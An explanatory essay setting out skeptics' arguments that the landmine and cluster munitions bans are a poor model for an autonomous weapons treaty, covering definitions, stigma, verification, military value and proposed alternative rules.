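# Why the cluster munitions ban may not be a model for an autonomous weapons treaty: the skeptics' case

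## The cluster munitions ban and the campaign that took it as a model

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters many small explosives, called submunitions, over an area. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans its members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring these weapons. It followed the example of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and campaigners won both treaties without the United States, Russia or China. Since 2013 another coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Its supporters cite the two earlier bans as evidence that such a treaty is possible and would matter even if the largest military powers did not join.

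Several American researchers doubt that the landmine and cluster munitions treaties show how to get rules for autonomous weapons, though most of these researchers would accept rules of some kind. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, has published some of their main work since 2015. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote the book *Army of None*, has led much of its research on the subject. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote with Scharre at CNAS and later directed a Pentagon office for policy on emerging capabilities. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, has studied past weapons bans to find out which conditions make them succeed.

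### Why unexploded submunitions led to a ban

Cluster munitions can be militarily useful. A single large bomb leaves one crater in a runway, which engineers can fill quickly, while a cluster munition may leave hundreds and close the airfield for days. Kevin Riordan gives this example in *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2014), an introduction to the treaty for the United Nations, but adds that armies seldom reserved the weapons for such specialized tasks. They used them against all kinds of targets, and in modern wars civilians are almost always near the target.

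The wide scatter endangers those civilians during an attack. The danger is worse afterwards, because some submunitions fail to explode on landing and lie in fields and streets until someone steps on them or picks them up. Many are shiny and brightly colored and look like toys.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), the United States and Britain reportedly dropped 2,000 cluster bombs containing 380,000 submunitions during the Kosovo air campaign of 1999. At the specified failure rate of 5 percent, 19,000 submunitions would have remained unexploded across Serbia. Many common models failed at rates of 5 percent to 15 percent or higher, and at 15 percent the same campaign would have left 57,000. Longer wars leave far more. Laos, which the United States bombed from 1964 to 1973, has reported that unexploded bombs make 37 percent of its farmable land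 unsafe.

Governments that wanted to keep cluster munitions proposed a reliability standard, such as a failure rate below 1 percent, and argued that the laws of war already prohibited indiscriminate attacks. Their opponents answered that bomblets fail more often in battle than in tests because they catch in trees or land in soft soil. In the summer of 2006, during its war with Hezbollah, Israel scattered up to 4 million bomblets over Lebanon. Even a 1 percent failure rate would have left about 40,000 of them unexploded. Riordan credits the sight of Lebanon's farms, schools and markets after the war with changing many governments' minds.

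### Two treaties negotiated outside the CCW

Governments first addressed both cluster munitions and autonomous weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva to negotiate limits on particular arms. The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Scharre and Lamberth call it "an extremely weak body" for that reason.

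When a review conference that discussed landmines opened in 1995, only 14 states supported a ban. More than 40 did by the time it closed in May 1996, according to Maslen and Herby's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998). But the conference produced only an amended protocol that still allowed antipersonnel mines. The Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, blames the consensus rule, which let opponents such as India and China weaken the text.

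Canada then invited states that wanted a ban to a meeting in Ottawa. At the end of that meeting, in October 1996, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised his guests by asking them to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria wrote the drafts. The final negotiation took place in Oslo in September 1997. Unlike in Geneva, only states that had endorsed the aim of a total ban could vote, and a two-thirds majority could settle any point on which consensus failed. The United States asked for an exception covering Korea and another for mines inside mixed weapons systems. The other delegations refused both, and a single objection could no longer stop them. By Maslen and Herby's count, 121 governments signed the treaty in December.

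Private organizations did much of the work. Six of them launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and by 1996 it was a network of 600 organizations from more than 40 countries, according to *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017). Its members publicized casualty figures, lobbied delegations and won Princess Diana's support. The campaign and its leader, Jody Williams, received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997.

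During these talks, some governments wanted a detailed verification system so that states could check each other's compliance. The International Committee of the Red Cross also favored checks, but urged governments not to let the question delay the ban, since states had largely respected older prohibitions that had no verification.

The cluster munitions ban took the same route a decade later. In November 2006 the CCW's members could not agree to begin negotiating a binding instrument, and on the last day of their conference Norway announced that it would start a process elsewhere. Support grew quickly, according to the United Nations' procedural history, *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012). In Oslo in February 2007, 46 states committed themselves to a treaty. A year later, in Wellington, 82 adopted a declaration calling for a final negotiating conference, in which only states that subscribed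 to the declaration could take part. In Dublin on 30 May 2008 all 107 participating states adopted the text, and 94 signed it that December. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament organization, noted that China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, all major users or producers, shunned the process.

Riordan observes that most of the early members had no cluster munitions to give up, and the treaty's definition exempted a few advanced types that some governments wanted to keep. But Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*, published in 2009, describes dozens of states that went from firmly defending the weapon to supporting a full ban between 2006 and the end of 2008.

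### How stigma is supposed to reach states outside a treaty

A treaty of this sort is called a standalone treaty. Willing states negotiate it outside the CCW so that no single government can block it, and it binds only those that join. To influence the hold-out states, its supporters rely on stigma, the disapproval that attaches to a weapon once much of the world has renounced it. As Riordan reports their reasoning, a large membership makes it harder for anyone, including governments that never signed, to maintain that the weapon has a legitimate role.

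Governments and investors can turn that disapproval into pressure. About 130 countries condemned Syria, a non-member, for its extensive use of cluster munitions in its civil war. Article 21 of the convention lets members fight alongside non-members, but requires them to discourage these allies from using cluster munitions and to urge them to join. The treaty has also led pension funds and other investors to pull out of companies that make the weapon.

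American policy offers the best evidence that states outside a ban still respond to it. In 2014 the United States pledged not to use antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, and Scharre and Lamberth, who are skeptical on much else, write that it changed its cluster munitions policy as a result of the 2008 treaty. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, argues that the bans on mines and cluster munitions restrained the United States and damaged the legitimacy of its position. She rejects the view that states only ban weapons they have no use for. Maslen and Herby point out that the vast majority of states observed two older bans, although two of the major powers voted against the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and a number of states took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against poison gas.

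Syria is evidence against the power of stigma, since the condemnation followed attacks that stigma had failed to prevent. The American pledge of 2014 was only a policy, so a later government could withdraw it without breaking any treaty. It also made an exception for the Korean Peninsula, where the United States most wanted mines. On this evidence, stigma can make a weapon politically harder to use, perhaps by enough to sway a government that has little need of it.

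### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Definitions of autonomous weapons usually start from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), also known as Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes it as the first policy on the subject that any country had announced. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can override it.

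The directive does not forbid such weapons, but it requires designers to make sure that the people who command or operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The phrase leaves open how much judgment is appropriate, and the Department of Defense kept it when revising the policy in January 2023. Supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden attack can go through ordinary approval if they do not select people as targets. Most other autonomous weapons that apply lethal force need the consent of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not cover mines, although they too go off without anyone deciding at that moment to attack.

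Armed forces already own many weapons that meet this definition or come close. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive systems with a supervised autonomous mode. These systems include the American Aegis system on ships, the land-based Patriot missile battery and the Dutch Goalkeeper gun. People set the rules in advance, and the system fires at any incoming missile or rocket that fits them, because a crew approving each shot would be too slow. The operators can shut it down, though perhaps not before it has fired on the wrong target. By the directive's wording, these are supervised autonomous weapons.

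Homing munitions fall just short of being autonomous weapons because a person selects the target. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 meters after launch, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered toward the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew had already found the ship and decided to sink it. Many modern air-to-air missiles work in a similar way, flying to a point in the sky before they turn on their own radar and look for an aircraft. Eric Lipton (2023) of the *New York Times* quotes Scharre comparing such a weapon to an attack dog that police send after a suspect.

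The directive classes these missiles as semi-autonomous on the assumption that crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the intended target is in view when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the weapon. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz found only one operational weapon of the loitering type, which searches a wide area with no person choosing or supervising its individual targets. It was Israel's Harpy, which flies a search pattern and dives into enemy radars.

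### The campaign and its case from precedent

Representatives of seven non-governmental organizations founded the new coalition in New York on 19 October 2012, according to the launch statement of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013). They came from groups such as Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada and the Nobel Women's Initiative, and several had worked on landmines. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, a veteran of the landmine campaign, became the first coordinator. Jody Williams also joined, and according to a conference report by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), she told activists in London that the landmine campaign had held its first conference there twenty years earlier. Horowitz and Macdonald describe the resemblance in organization, publicity and appeal to the laws of war as deliberate.

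The campaign began by demanding a preemptive ban, one adopted before anyone had used the weapon in war. It now has more than 300 member organizations and seeks a treaty to "prohibit and regulate", according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. The fullest statement of the original case is Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which Bonnie Docherty wrote and edited with colleagues at Harvard Law School. It concerns "fully autonomous weapons", which select and attack targets without meaningful human control over each attack. Docherty and her colleagues distinguish these from automatic missile defenses, which carry out a programmed sequence in a more structured setting, and from remotely controlled armed drones. A ban would not cover those drones or civilian robotics.

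They argue from history that skeptics have been wrong before. Opponents of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties had often said that a ban would never be possible, but states adopted both. States had by then also prohibited poison gas, biological weapons and chemical weapons. They had sometimes acted before there were victims, as in 1995, when the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before any army had begun to deploy them.

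The history of cluster munitions is also an argument against milder rules. Before 2008, the weapon's defenders often described a lawful attack on a lone military target in an empty desert. But armies that had stockpiled the weapon used it in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and in Lebanon in 2006. Human Rights Watch expects that if states permit autonomous weapons only in special settings, such as the deep sea, armies will likewise use them elsewhere. A complete ban is also easier to enforce, because any use is a violation and nobody has to establish whether a particular attack met the conditions. It also creates a stronger stigma, which Human Rights Watch expects to influence even states that never join. However, the evidence offered for the earlier treaties' success is the number of members and their general compliance, which is weaker evidence of any effect on states that stayed out.

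Some governments had objected that talks could not begin until everyone agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. Human Rights Watch replied that negotiators had settled the definitions last in the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The Oslo process began with the loose phrase "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", and states agreed on the final definition only in the closing negotiations. Maslen and Herby likewise report that delegates to the landmine talks were still arguing at the last conference over what counted as an antipersonnel mine, although they had a definition from the CCW to argue about.

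Even the CCW's failures fitted the pattern, because governments had studied landmines and cluster munitions there before some of them left to negotiate bans elsewhere. Human Rights Watch called the CCW an "incubator" for those bans. Its members had been holding informal meetings on autonomous weapons since 2014, and by November 2016 fourteen states had endorsed a ban. Fourteen had also supported a landmine ban at the CCW's 1995 conference, two years before 121 governments signed one.

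## The first objections, 2015 to 2018

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch presented the CCW's ban on blinding lasers as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015) replied the same month in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. She accepts that the laser ban has worked, since no member has violated it and no state has used such lasers in war, but attributes this to how little states gave up by accepting it.

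The ban on blinding lasers covers only those designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers for aiming, even if these incidentally blind someone, and dazzlers, which blind people temporarily and which American troops used in Iraq. Even lasers built to kill remain legal. States therefore knew exactly what they were giving up and had a substitute for it. In Crootof's view, autonomous weapons are more like crossbows and submarines, which rulers and governments tried and failed to ban.

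### Twelve conditions for a successful ban

That judgment rests on a longer study, Crootof's *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), which reviews nine kinds of weapons and warfare that states have banned or tried to ban. She calls a ban successful if states adopt it and it limits the use of the weapon.

Most of the failed restrictions covered weapons that were very effective and had no substitute at the time. Pope Urban II forbade crossbows in wars between Christians in 1096, but the ban failed almost immediately. In 1899, 24 states ratified a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. By the time the ban came up for renewal in 1907, the Wright brothers had flown, and France, Italy, Japan, Spain and Russia did not ratify it again. Treaties of the 1930s required submarines to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Submarines have no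 room for extra people and depend on stealth. In the Second World War, every state with submarines except Japan broke the rule.

Crootof found eight traits that seem to make success more likely. Sean Watts, another legal scholar, found seven in a similar study, and Crootof merged the two lists into twelve conditions. The table lists them in her order, with her judgment of autonomous weapons in the middle column. The right-hand column, which is not hers, applies the same conditions to cluster munitions as they stood when states negotiated the ban in 2007 and 2008.

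| Condition | Autonomous weapons | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | No: some react faster than any person | No: useful against airfields, for example |
| Other means can do the same job | No | In part: ordinary bombs can hit most of the same targets |
| The weapon is familiar and its effects are well understood | No | Yes, after decades of use |
| Earlier rules cover it or similar weapons | No | Yes: the Mine Ban Treaty and a 2003 CCW protocol on unexploded munitions |
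| It is unlikely to disrupt society or warfare | No | Yes |
| Armed forces have not yet adopted it | No | No |
| It causes needless suffering | Not necessarily | Disputed: the main concern was civilians |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | Not necessarily | Disputed |
| It is notorious enough to rouse the public | Yes | Yes, above all after Lebanon |
| Enough states are committed | No | Many states, but few of the main producers |
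| The ban is clear and narrow | No | Mostly, with exceptions in the definition |
| Others can identify violations | No | Yes: unexploded submunitions stay on the ground |

Autonomous weapons meet one condition, public concern. Cluster munitions clearly met five and partly met several more, though some of these judgments are debatable. They were banned despite failing two conditions that might seem essential, since armies found them useful and already owned them. Crootof allows for such exceptions. Chemical weapons have proved useful in many situations, yet their ban is among the most effective. She does not try to say how much weight each condition deserves.

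Crootof wrote that the success of the cluster munitions ban "has yet to be determined". She doubted that a treaty can count as successful if the states that make and use the weapon stay out. In 2015 the ban had 89 members, but many of the states that had recently used cluster munitions were not among them.

Cluster munitions and autonomous weapons differ most in how easily people can recognize them. Anyone can see that a bomb has scattered bomblets, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether a person approved a robot's shot. Published reports conflict even on how much the SGR-A1, a sentry gun used in Korea, can do by itself. This uncertainty makes violations hard to prove and a ban hard to word.

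### Why the definition could wait in 1997

Horowitz and Macdonald, like Human Rights Watch, observe that the landmine negotiators agreed on "a ban first and a definition later", but they think this order would fail for autonomous weapons because the category is so broad.

The landmine negotiators could put off defining the weapon because they already knew roughly what they meant by it. They disagreed about borderline cases, such as antivehicle mines that explode when someone tampers with them, which the treaty permits. The cluster munitions negotiators did much the same. Their final definition depends on details such as the number and weight of the submunitions, and it allowed Australia to keep an artillery shell that releases two antitank submunitions. Because such exceptions appeared only in the definition, the ban itself still sounded absolute.

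Governments disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, even in the central cases. A broad definition would include computer-guided weapons that arguably select their own targets after launch, while the British government counted only systems with advanced cognitive abilities. A state that endorsed a ban before the definition was settled could not know whether it was giving up much of its arsenal or none of it. *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014) had already criticized some activists for blurring the line between "killer robots" and precision-guided weapons, which it credits with greatly reducing civilian casualties.

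Crootof proposes her own definition of autonomous weapons, and some weapons already in service meet it. She concludes that the whole class cannot be inherently illegal, because armies already use some autonomous weapons lawfully, and that governments that own such weapons will be reluctant to give them up.

Crootof also describes a dilemma in drafting a ban. If the treaty defines autonomous weapons broadly, states will refuse to join. If it covers only machines that reason like people, states may join readily, but the treaty will not restrict the weapons they are building. The narrow definition might even ban the wrong machines. Crootof cites Nicolas Marsh, who pointed out that campaigners object to robots because they cannot make human ethical judgments, while a robot with human-level reasoning presumably could.

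Many campaigners preferred to speak of weapons without "meaningful human control". Horowitz and Macdonald reply that this only shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. Human Rights Watch thought there was enough agreement to start. Most governments that had spoken on the subject described a future weapon that would select and attack targets without human control. But they used different phrases for that control, and agreement on a future weapon does not settle whether a government may keep an existing one, such as a Patriot battery or a Harpy.

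Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch gave Scharre a tactical reason for waiting to define the weapons. Once people discuss a definition, he said, they start to discuss exceptions. The same had happened with landmines and cluster munitions, but only after states had committed to a ban whose main object they all recognized.

### Weapons without known victims

Landmine campaigners could show governments photographs of injured people and count the casualties. Horowitz and Macdonald write that this evidence shocked and shamed governments, and that it supported the legal argument that mines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. In 2017, campaigners against autonomous weapons had no comparable victims to point to; reports of deaths came later. It was even possible that accurate machines, which do not tire and are not driven by revenge, would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

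Human Rights Watch considered the absence of victims a reason to act. It borrowed the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which governments need not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible harm. It argued that critics of a ban could not prove that better technology would make the weapons safe, and that armies that had invested in them would be unwilling to give them up. This is a good argument for an early ban, but it does not answer Horowitz and Macdonald's point that campaigners find it harder to persuade governments with predictions than with casualties.

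Supporters of the blinding laser ban had no victims to point to either, but everyone could imagine going blind, and the ban also protected soldiers. In *Army of None*, Scharre observes that concern for civilians has never produced a successful preemptive ban. That concern was decisive in the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, but it followed decades of injuries.

### What armies would give up

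Horowitz and Macdonald think military value may be the most important difference between landmines and autonomous weapons. By the 1990s newer technologies could protect borders and slow troops better than mines, except perhaps in Korea, so the landmine ban met fairly weak opposition. Autonomous weapons might defend against swarms of missiles, fight at machine speed and keep working when radio links fail. A state without them could be at a disadvantage against one that had them. China and Russia were investing in the technology, and Horowitz and Macdonald did not expect either country to obey a treaty that denied it something it needed.

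In a talk about his book, published as Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), Scharre explained that an enemy can cut a drone off from its human crew by jamming the radio link. Russia had jammed American drones in Syria. If a drone that has lost contact finds a mobile missile launcher in North Korea, whose position nobody could have known in advance, its programmers must already have decided whether it may attack.

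In his talk, Scharre also described an autonomous weapon that turned out to be of little use. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly beyond the horizon and search for Soviet ships, but it retired the missile in the 1990s. People familiar with the weapon told Scharre they had struggled to say when a crew should fire it. Each ship carried only a few, they were expensive and they did not come back, so it made little sense to launch one without knowing where the enemy was. A drone that finds nothing can return, so Scharre thought armies might use more such weapons in the future.

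The skeptics disagree about how much of this military value is proven. Crootof calls autonomous weapons "uniquely effective" because some already do what no person could. Horowitz and Macdonald say the weapons' effectiveness is uncertain, and that states will hesitate to ban something that may prove useful. In his book, Scharre notes that uncertainty can also help a ban, since governments may not want to start an arms race over a weapon of doubtful worth. Much of the demonstrated value comes from missile defenses, which Human Rights Watch would exclude from its proposed ban. The argument from military value is therefore stronger against a broad ban than against a narrow one.

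A weapon's reputation can also change. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, political scientists who studied the campaigns against mines and lasers, report that armies had long regarded mines as effective, even indispensable. Campaigners publicized research showing that mines had little influence on the outcome of wars. On this account, the landmine campaign helped create the reputation for low military value that Horowitz and Macdonald treat as one of its advantages. Cluster munitions still had recognized uses when states banned them. Still, a new weapon is harder to discredit than an old one because it has no record yet.

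Another objection is that autonomous technology has both civilian and military uses. Scharre told his Carnegie Council audience that the technology behind self-driving cars may also be used in war, and that high school students could build the simple foam drones he had watched fighting in swarms. But he rejects the idea that this makes a ban impossible. The treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions prohibit the weapons without trying to restrict the underlying technology. Human Rights Watch likewise wanted to ban the development only of technology that could be used solely for autonomous weapons or was explicitly intended for them.

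### Who supported a ban

Scharre also found that the governments supporting the campaign were not the ones that had led the efforts to ban landmines and cluster munitions, which were democracies concerned about civilians, such as Canada and Norway. His book lists 22 supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons, including Pakistan, Cuba, the Holy See and Brazil. The list does not include Canada, Norway, Switzerland or any major military power. He suspects that most of the 22 wanted to restrain stronger countries and had nothing to give up themselves.

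The missing leadership was a weakness, but Scharre's reading of the motives is harder to prove. It also overstates the contrast with the cluster munitions convention, since most of that convention's early members had no stockpiles to give up either.

Scharre mainly objected that campaigners gave the leading military powers no strategic reason to agree to a ban. They relied on stigma, but the strong stigma against chemical weapons had not stopped some dictators from using them. A ban might therefore disarm only the states that obey the law, a worry he later included in a broader theory of arms control. He thought the great powers might respond better to the danger that autonomous weapons could start or escalate a war by accident. The discussions in Geneva had given that danger little attention compared with the harm to civilians.

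Scharre agrees with the campaigners that complete bans have usually lasted better than rules about when and where armies may use a weapon, as his own history shows. In the Future of Life Institute interview *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), he recalls that the older rules allowed landmines if armies marked and recorded the minefields. Many armies scattered them from the air instead, and other countries concluded that they had to ban the weapon altogether. He calls the same argument about autonomous weapons "pretty reasonable and defensible". But he thinks a complete ban must clearly define what it prohibits, and he does not think the term "autonomous weapons" does that.

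### Rules the skeptics would accept

Crootof wants a binding treaty soon, because otherwise the law will follow whatever armies do. She proposes a framework convention, in which states would first agree on definitions and general principles, then negotiate separate protocols on harder subjects such as accountability and the spread of the weapons. They could amend one protocol without reopening the rest.

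One protocol might require a weapon to contact its operator at regular intervals and shut itself down if the operator does not renew permission. Others could bar autonomous weapons from targeting people or operating in cities, or hold states responsible for what the weapons do. Crootof rejects a total ban, but if talks in the CCW failed, she would accept a treaty negotiated outside it to get around a veto, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions.

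Crootof admits that the framework treaty would have little or no force and that states could ignore the later protocols. Her plan also needs a definition at the start, although governments may accept one more easily if the first treaty requires little of them. Campaigners claim that a complete ban is easier to enforce, but Crootof replies that autonomy will increase gradually and that regulation can handle gray areas better than a ban can.

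Scharre (2018) argues in *Army of None* for using the technology where it can make war more precise and humane, without giving up human judgment. Besides a full ban, he considers three options. States could ban only autonomous weapons that target people, which would still allow missile defenses and radar-hunting weapons such as the Harpy. They could agree on "rules of the road" for how autonomous systems behave, to make accidental clashes less likely. Or they could adopt a general principle that human judgment must play a part in the use of force.

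The last option had the most diplomatic support. Horowitz and Macdonald also urged governments to keep discussing the proper role of humans in decisions to use force. The World Economic Forum's 2017 article *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* explains the appeal of this approach: a rule about the human role should last longer than one about a particular technology, because machines keep changing and people do not.

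However, both sides of the old dispute can endorse the principle of human judgment and still disagree about the Harpy. Human Rights Watch insists on human control over each attack, because designers and commanders cannot foresee everything a weapon will meet after launch. Others think it is enough for people to exercise control when they design and deploy the weapon.

Writing in 2020, Rosert and Sauer accept much of the skeptics' diagnosis but still want a binding treaty. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who had warned about autonomous weapons before the campaign existed. Rosert and Sauer conclude that the campaign copied its predecessors too closely. "Mines maim civilians" is a simple message about a recognizable object, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and switch on or off, and it leaves no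 characteristic wound. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the problem sound like science fiction, which helps governments that call the talks premature.

The skeptics want the campaign to argue less that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better technology may weaken that claim, and more that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity. They also want it to seek a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. The campaign had already begun to move in this direction in 2019.

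Rosert and Sauer's third proposal was to stay in the CCW and press for majority votes there, since the convention works by consensus out of tradition and does not strictly require it. They thought it too early to leave because only 30 states supported a ban and no government had taken the lead, as Canada did on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. Yet the cluster munitions campaign had started from a similar position. Just 25 states backed the declaration that preceded Norway's invitation to Oslo, and some feared that too few would come. Several of those 25 were European middle powers, a group whose support Rosert and Sauer found missing for a ban on autonomous weapons. Majority voting would stop one government from blocking a text, but it could not make the United States, Russia or China accept the result.

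## The case widened to hold-out states and verification, 2019 to 2022

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions did some good without the United States, Russia and China. In *The United States should drop its opposition to a killer robot treaty*, Lisa Bergstrom (2019) argued that a treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve much less without them. She thought campaigners had a good chance of winning a standalone treaty but doubted that it would restrain the most important armies.

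Many kinds of armies had used landmines and cluster munitions for decades, so each government that gave them up made civilians somewhat safer, whatever the major powers did. Bergstrom expected only the most advanced militaries to field autonomous weapons "for some time", and a treaty without those states would mostly bind states that had nothing to give up. She did not expect stigma to restrain the states that stayed out. Even the taboos against chemical and nuclear weapons seemed to be weakening, and she could not imagine Russia limiting its program because of a treaty it had not helped write.

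### A treaty built on American policy

Bergstrom preferred a more modest treaty, negotiated in the CCW with the agreement of the major military powers. Her model was the negotiation of the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The United States had long resisted any such rule because it might interfere with other military lasers. During the CCW talks, however, the Department of Defense adopted its own limited ban. American negotiators used that policy to broker a compromise between governments that wanted a broader ban and those that wanted none.

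She thought the 2012 directive, with its "appropriate levels of human judgment", could serve the same purpose if the United States first strengthened it. She admitted that Russia might still refuse to negotiate, but expected American support to put it under much more pressure.

Human Rights Watch had cited blinding lasers to show that a preemptive ban can work, and Crootof had replied that states gave up little by accepting that ban. Bergstrom concedes that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons differ in military usefulness and borrows only the diplomatic method, but the difference affects the method too. In 1995 the Pentagon renounced a particular weapon, while its 2012 directive forbids no autonomous weapon outright. A treaty with wording similar to the directive's would require little of any state, and Bergstrom does not say how much stronger the policy would have to be.

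The CCW, which included the main hold-out states, had also tried to regulate cluster munitions after the 2008 ban. Its members failed to adopt a draft protocol in 2011, which, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, effectively ended the CCW's work on the weapon. A treaty that includes the major powers may be worth more than one without them, but it is harder to agree on.

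### When states want arms control and can achieve it

In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth asked the broader question of why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. They adapted the conditions that Crootof and Watts had listed, and grouped them under desirability and feasibility. They count an agreement as successful only if it restrains what states build, deploy or use.

Desirability depends on the balance between a weapon's military value and its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to political or military stability. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical weapons, but they are so powerful that the states that have them will not give them up. Gas is also useful in war, because soldiers in masks see, breathe and shoot less well, but most states have decided that this advantage is not worth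 the suffering and the risk that the enemy will use gas in return.

Their account centers on the fear of retaliation in kind. They note that Germany never used gas in the Second World War against powers that could retaliate with it, whereas Syria's government gassed its own people without fear of retribution. If they are right, a standalone treaty has a serious weakness, because the hold-out states have not promised its members any restraint.

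Whether an arms control agreement is feasible depends on four things. States need a clear rule, preferably a focal point, which is a rule simple enough that rivals understand it the same way, such as "no gas". They must be able to obey the rule in war. Submarine crews, for example, could not obey treaties that required them to rescue merchant sailors. States also need some way to tell whether others are obeying. Finally, an agreement has a better chance if it needs fewer states. The United States and the Soviet Union could manage very complicated missile treaties because only two governments had to agree.

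Scharre and Lamberth do not rate the two weapons factor by factor. The table does so, drawing mainly on their account.

| Factor | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Moderate: useful, but often replaceable | Potentially high, still uncertain in 2022 |
| Perceived horribleness | High: they kill civilians long after a war | Disputed: mostly predicted harm |
| Clarity | High in the main rule, lower in the definition | Low: no agreed boundary |
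| Ability to comply | High: armies can destroy their stocks | Uncertain, above all when radio links fail |
| Verification | Fairly easy: submunitions remain on the ground | Hard: the difference may lie in software |
| States needed | Many, but each new member helps | Few or many, depending on how far the weapons spread |

The difference in the first row is one of degree. American policy since 2017 has still allowed commanders to approve cluster munitions that leave more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded, so the United States evidently thought it might need them. Autonomous weapons are attractive for their speed and resistance to jamming, and Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* adds that they may make up for a shortage of soldiers and that armies can afford to lose them if they are cheap.

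The skeptics cannot fully rely on both arguments in the last row, because Bergstrom and the CNAS study start from opposite assumptions. Bergstrom expected few armies to have autonomous weapons, in which case a treaty would need the very states most likely to refuse. Scharre and Lamberth, in the CNAS study, expect the underlying technology to be widely available. Many more governments would then have to agree, but a treaty without the major powers could still restrain a good number of users, as the cluster munitions convention does.

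### A technology with many uses

Scharre and Lamberth describe AI as more than dual use, meaning useful to both civilians and militaries. They call it a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine. They think governments are therefore unlikely to stop its spread by restricting exports, although such restrictions have worked fairly well for nuclear technology. They also think AI provides no natural focal point for arms control. A promise of "no AI" in war would resemble a late nineteenth-century promise of "no industrialization", which would have required states to decide whether a civilian railway could carry troops. Much military AI is used outside weapons, for tasks such as predicting when equipment will need repair or sorting through images.

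They do not conclude that arms control is hopeless. In the industrial age, governments tried to restrict submarines, aircraft, poison gas and exploding bullets, with mixed results. The failures came from the way armies and navies used the weapons in war, not from difficulty defining a submarine or from factories also making engines for civilians. Dual use is therefore a strong objection to controlling AI as a whole, but a weaker one to banning a particular weapon that relies on it.

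The weaker objection still has some force, because autonomy is hard to isolate. *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group that favors regulation, concedes that the technology has spread from a handful of weapons into sensors, drones and command networks. It adds that few states are prepared to prohibit what they see as the future of warfare. A more recent essay from the Hoover Institution lists dual use as one of four connected obstacles, along with vague definitions, rivalry between states and verification.

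### The exemptions in the cluster munitions ban

Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth admire the drafting, which gives the ban a simple rule and puts the exceptions in the definition. The convention covers munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. But a munition does not count as a cluster munition if it meets all five of these conditions:

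- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic mechanism that makes it destroy itself.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The SMArt 155, the German-made artillery shell that Australia wanted to keep, falls outside the ban on these grounds, according to EDR Magazine's *SMArt is back!*

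The third condition links the two debates because it requires a submunition to find its own target. Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, explains how such weapons work. The shell opens above the target area, and a parachute or small wings slow each submunition's fall. The submunition spins as it descends, so its sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral, and it compares what they detect with stored profiles. The submunition in one version of the BONUS shell attacks only if a laser scan shows an object of the right height and width and an infrared sensor detects the right heat. It then fires a metal slug into the thin armor on top of the vehicle, at more than two kilometers per second in typical designs. If it finds no suitable target, it does not fire, and most models then self-destruct.

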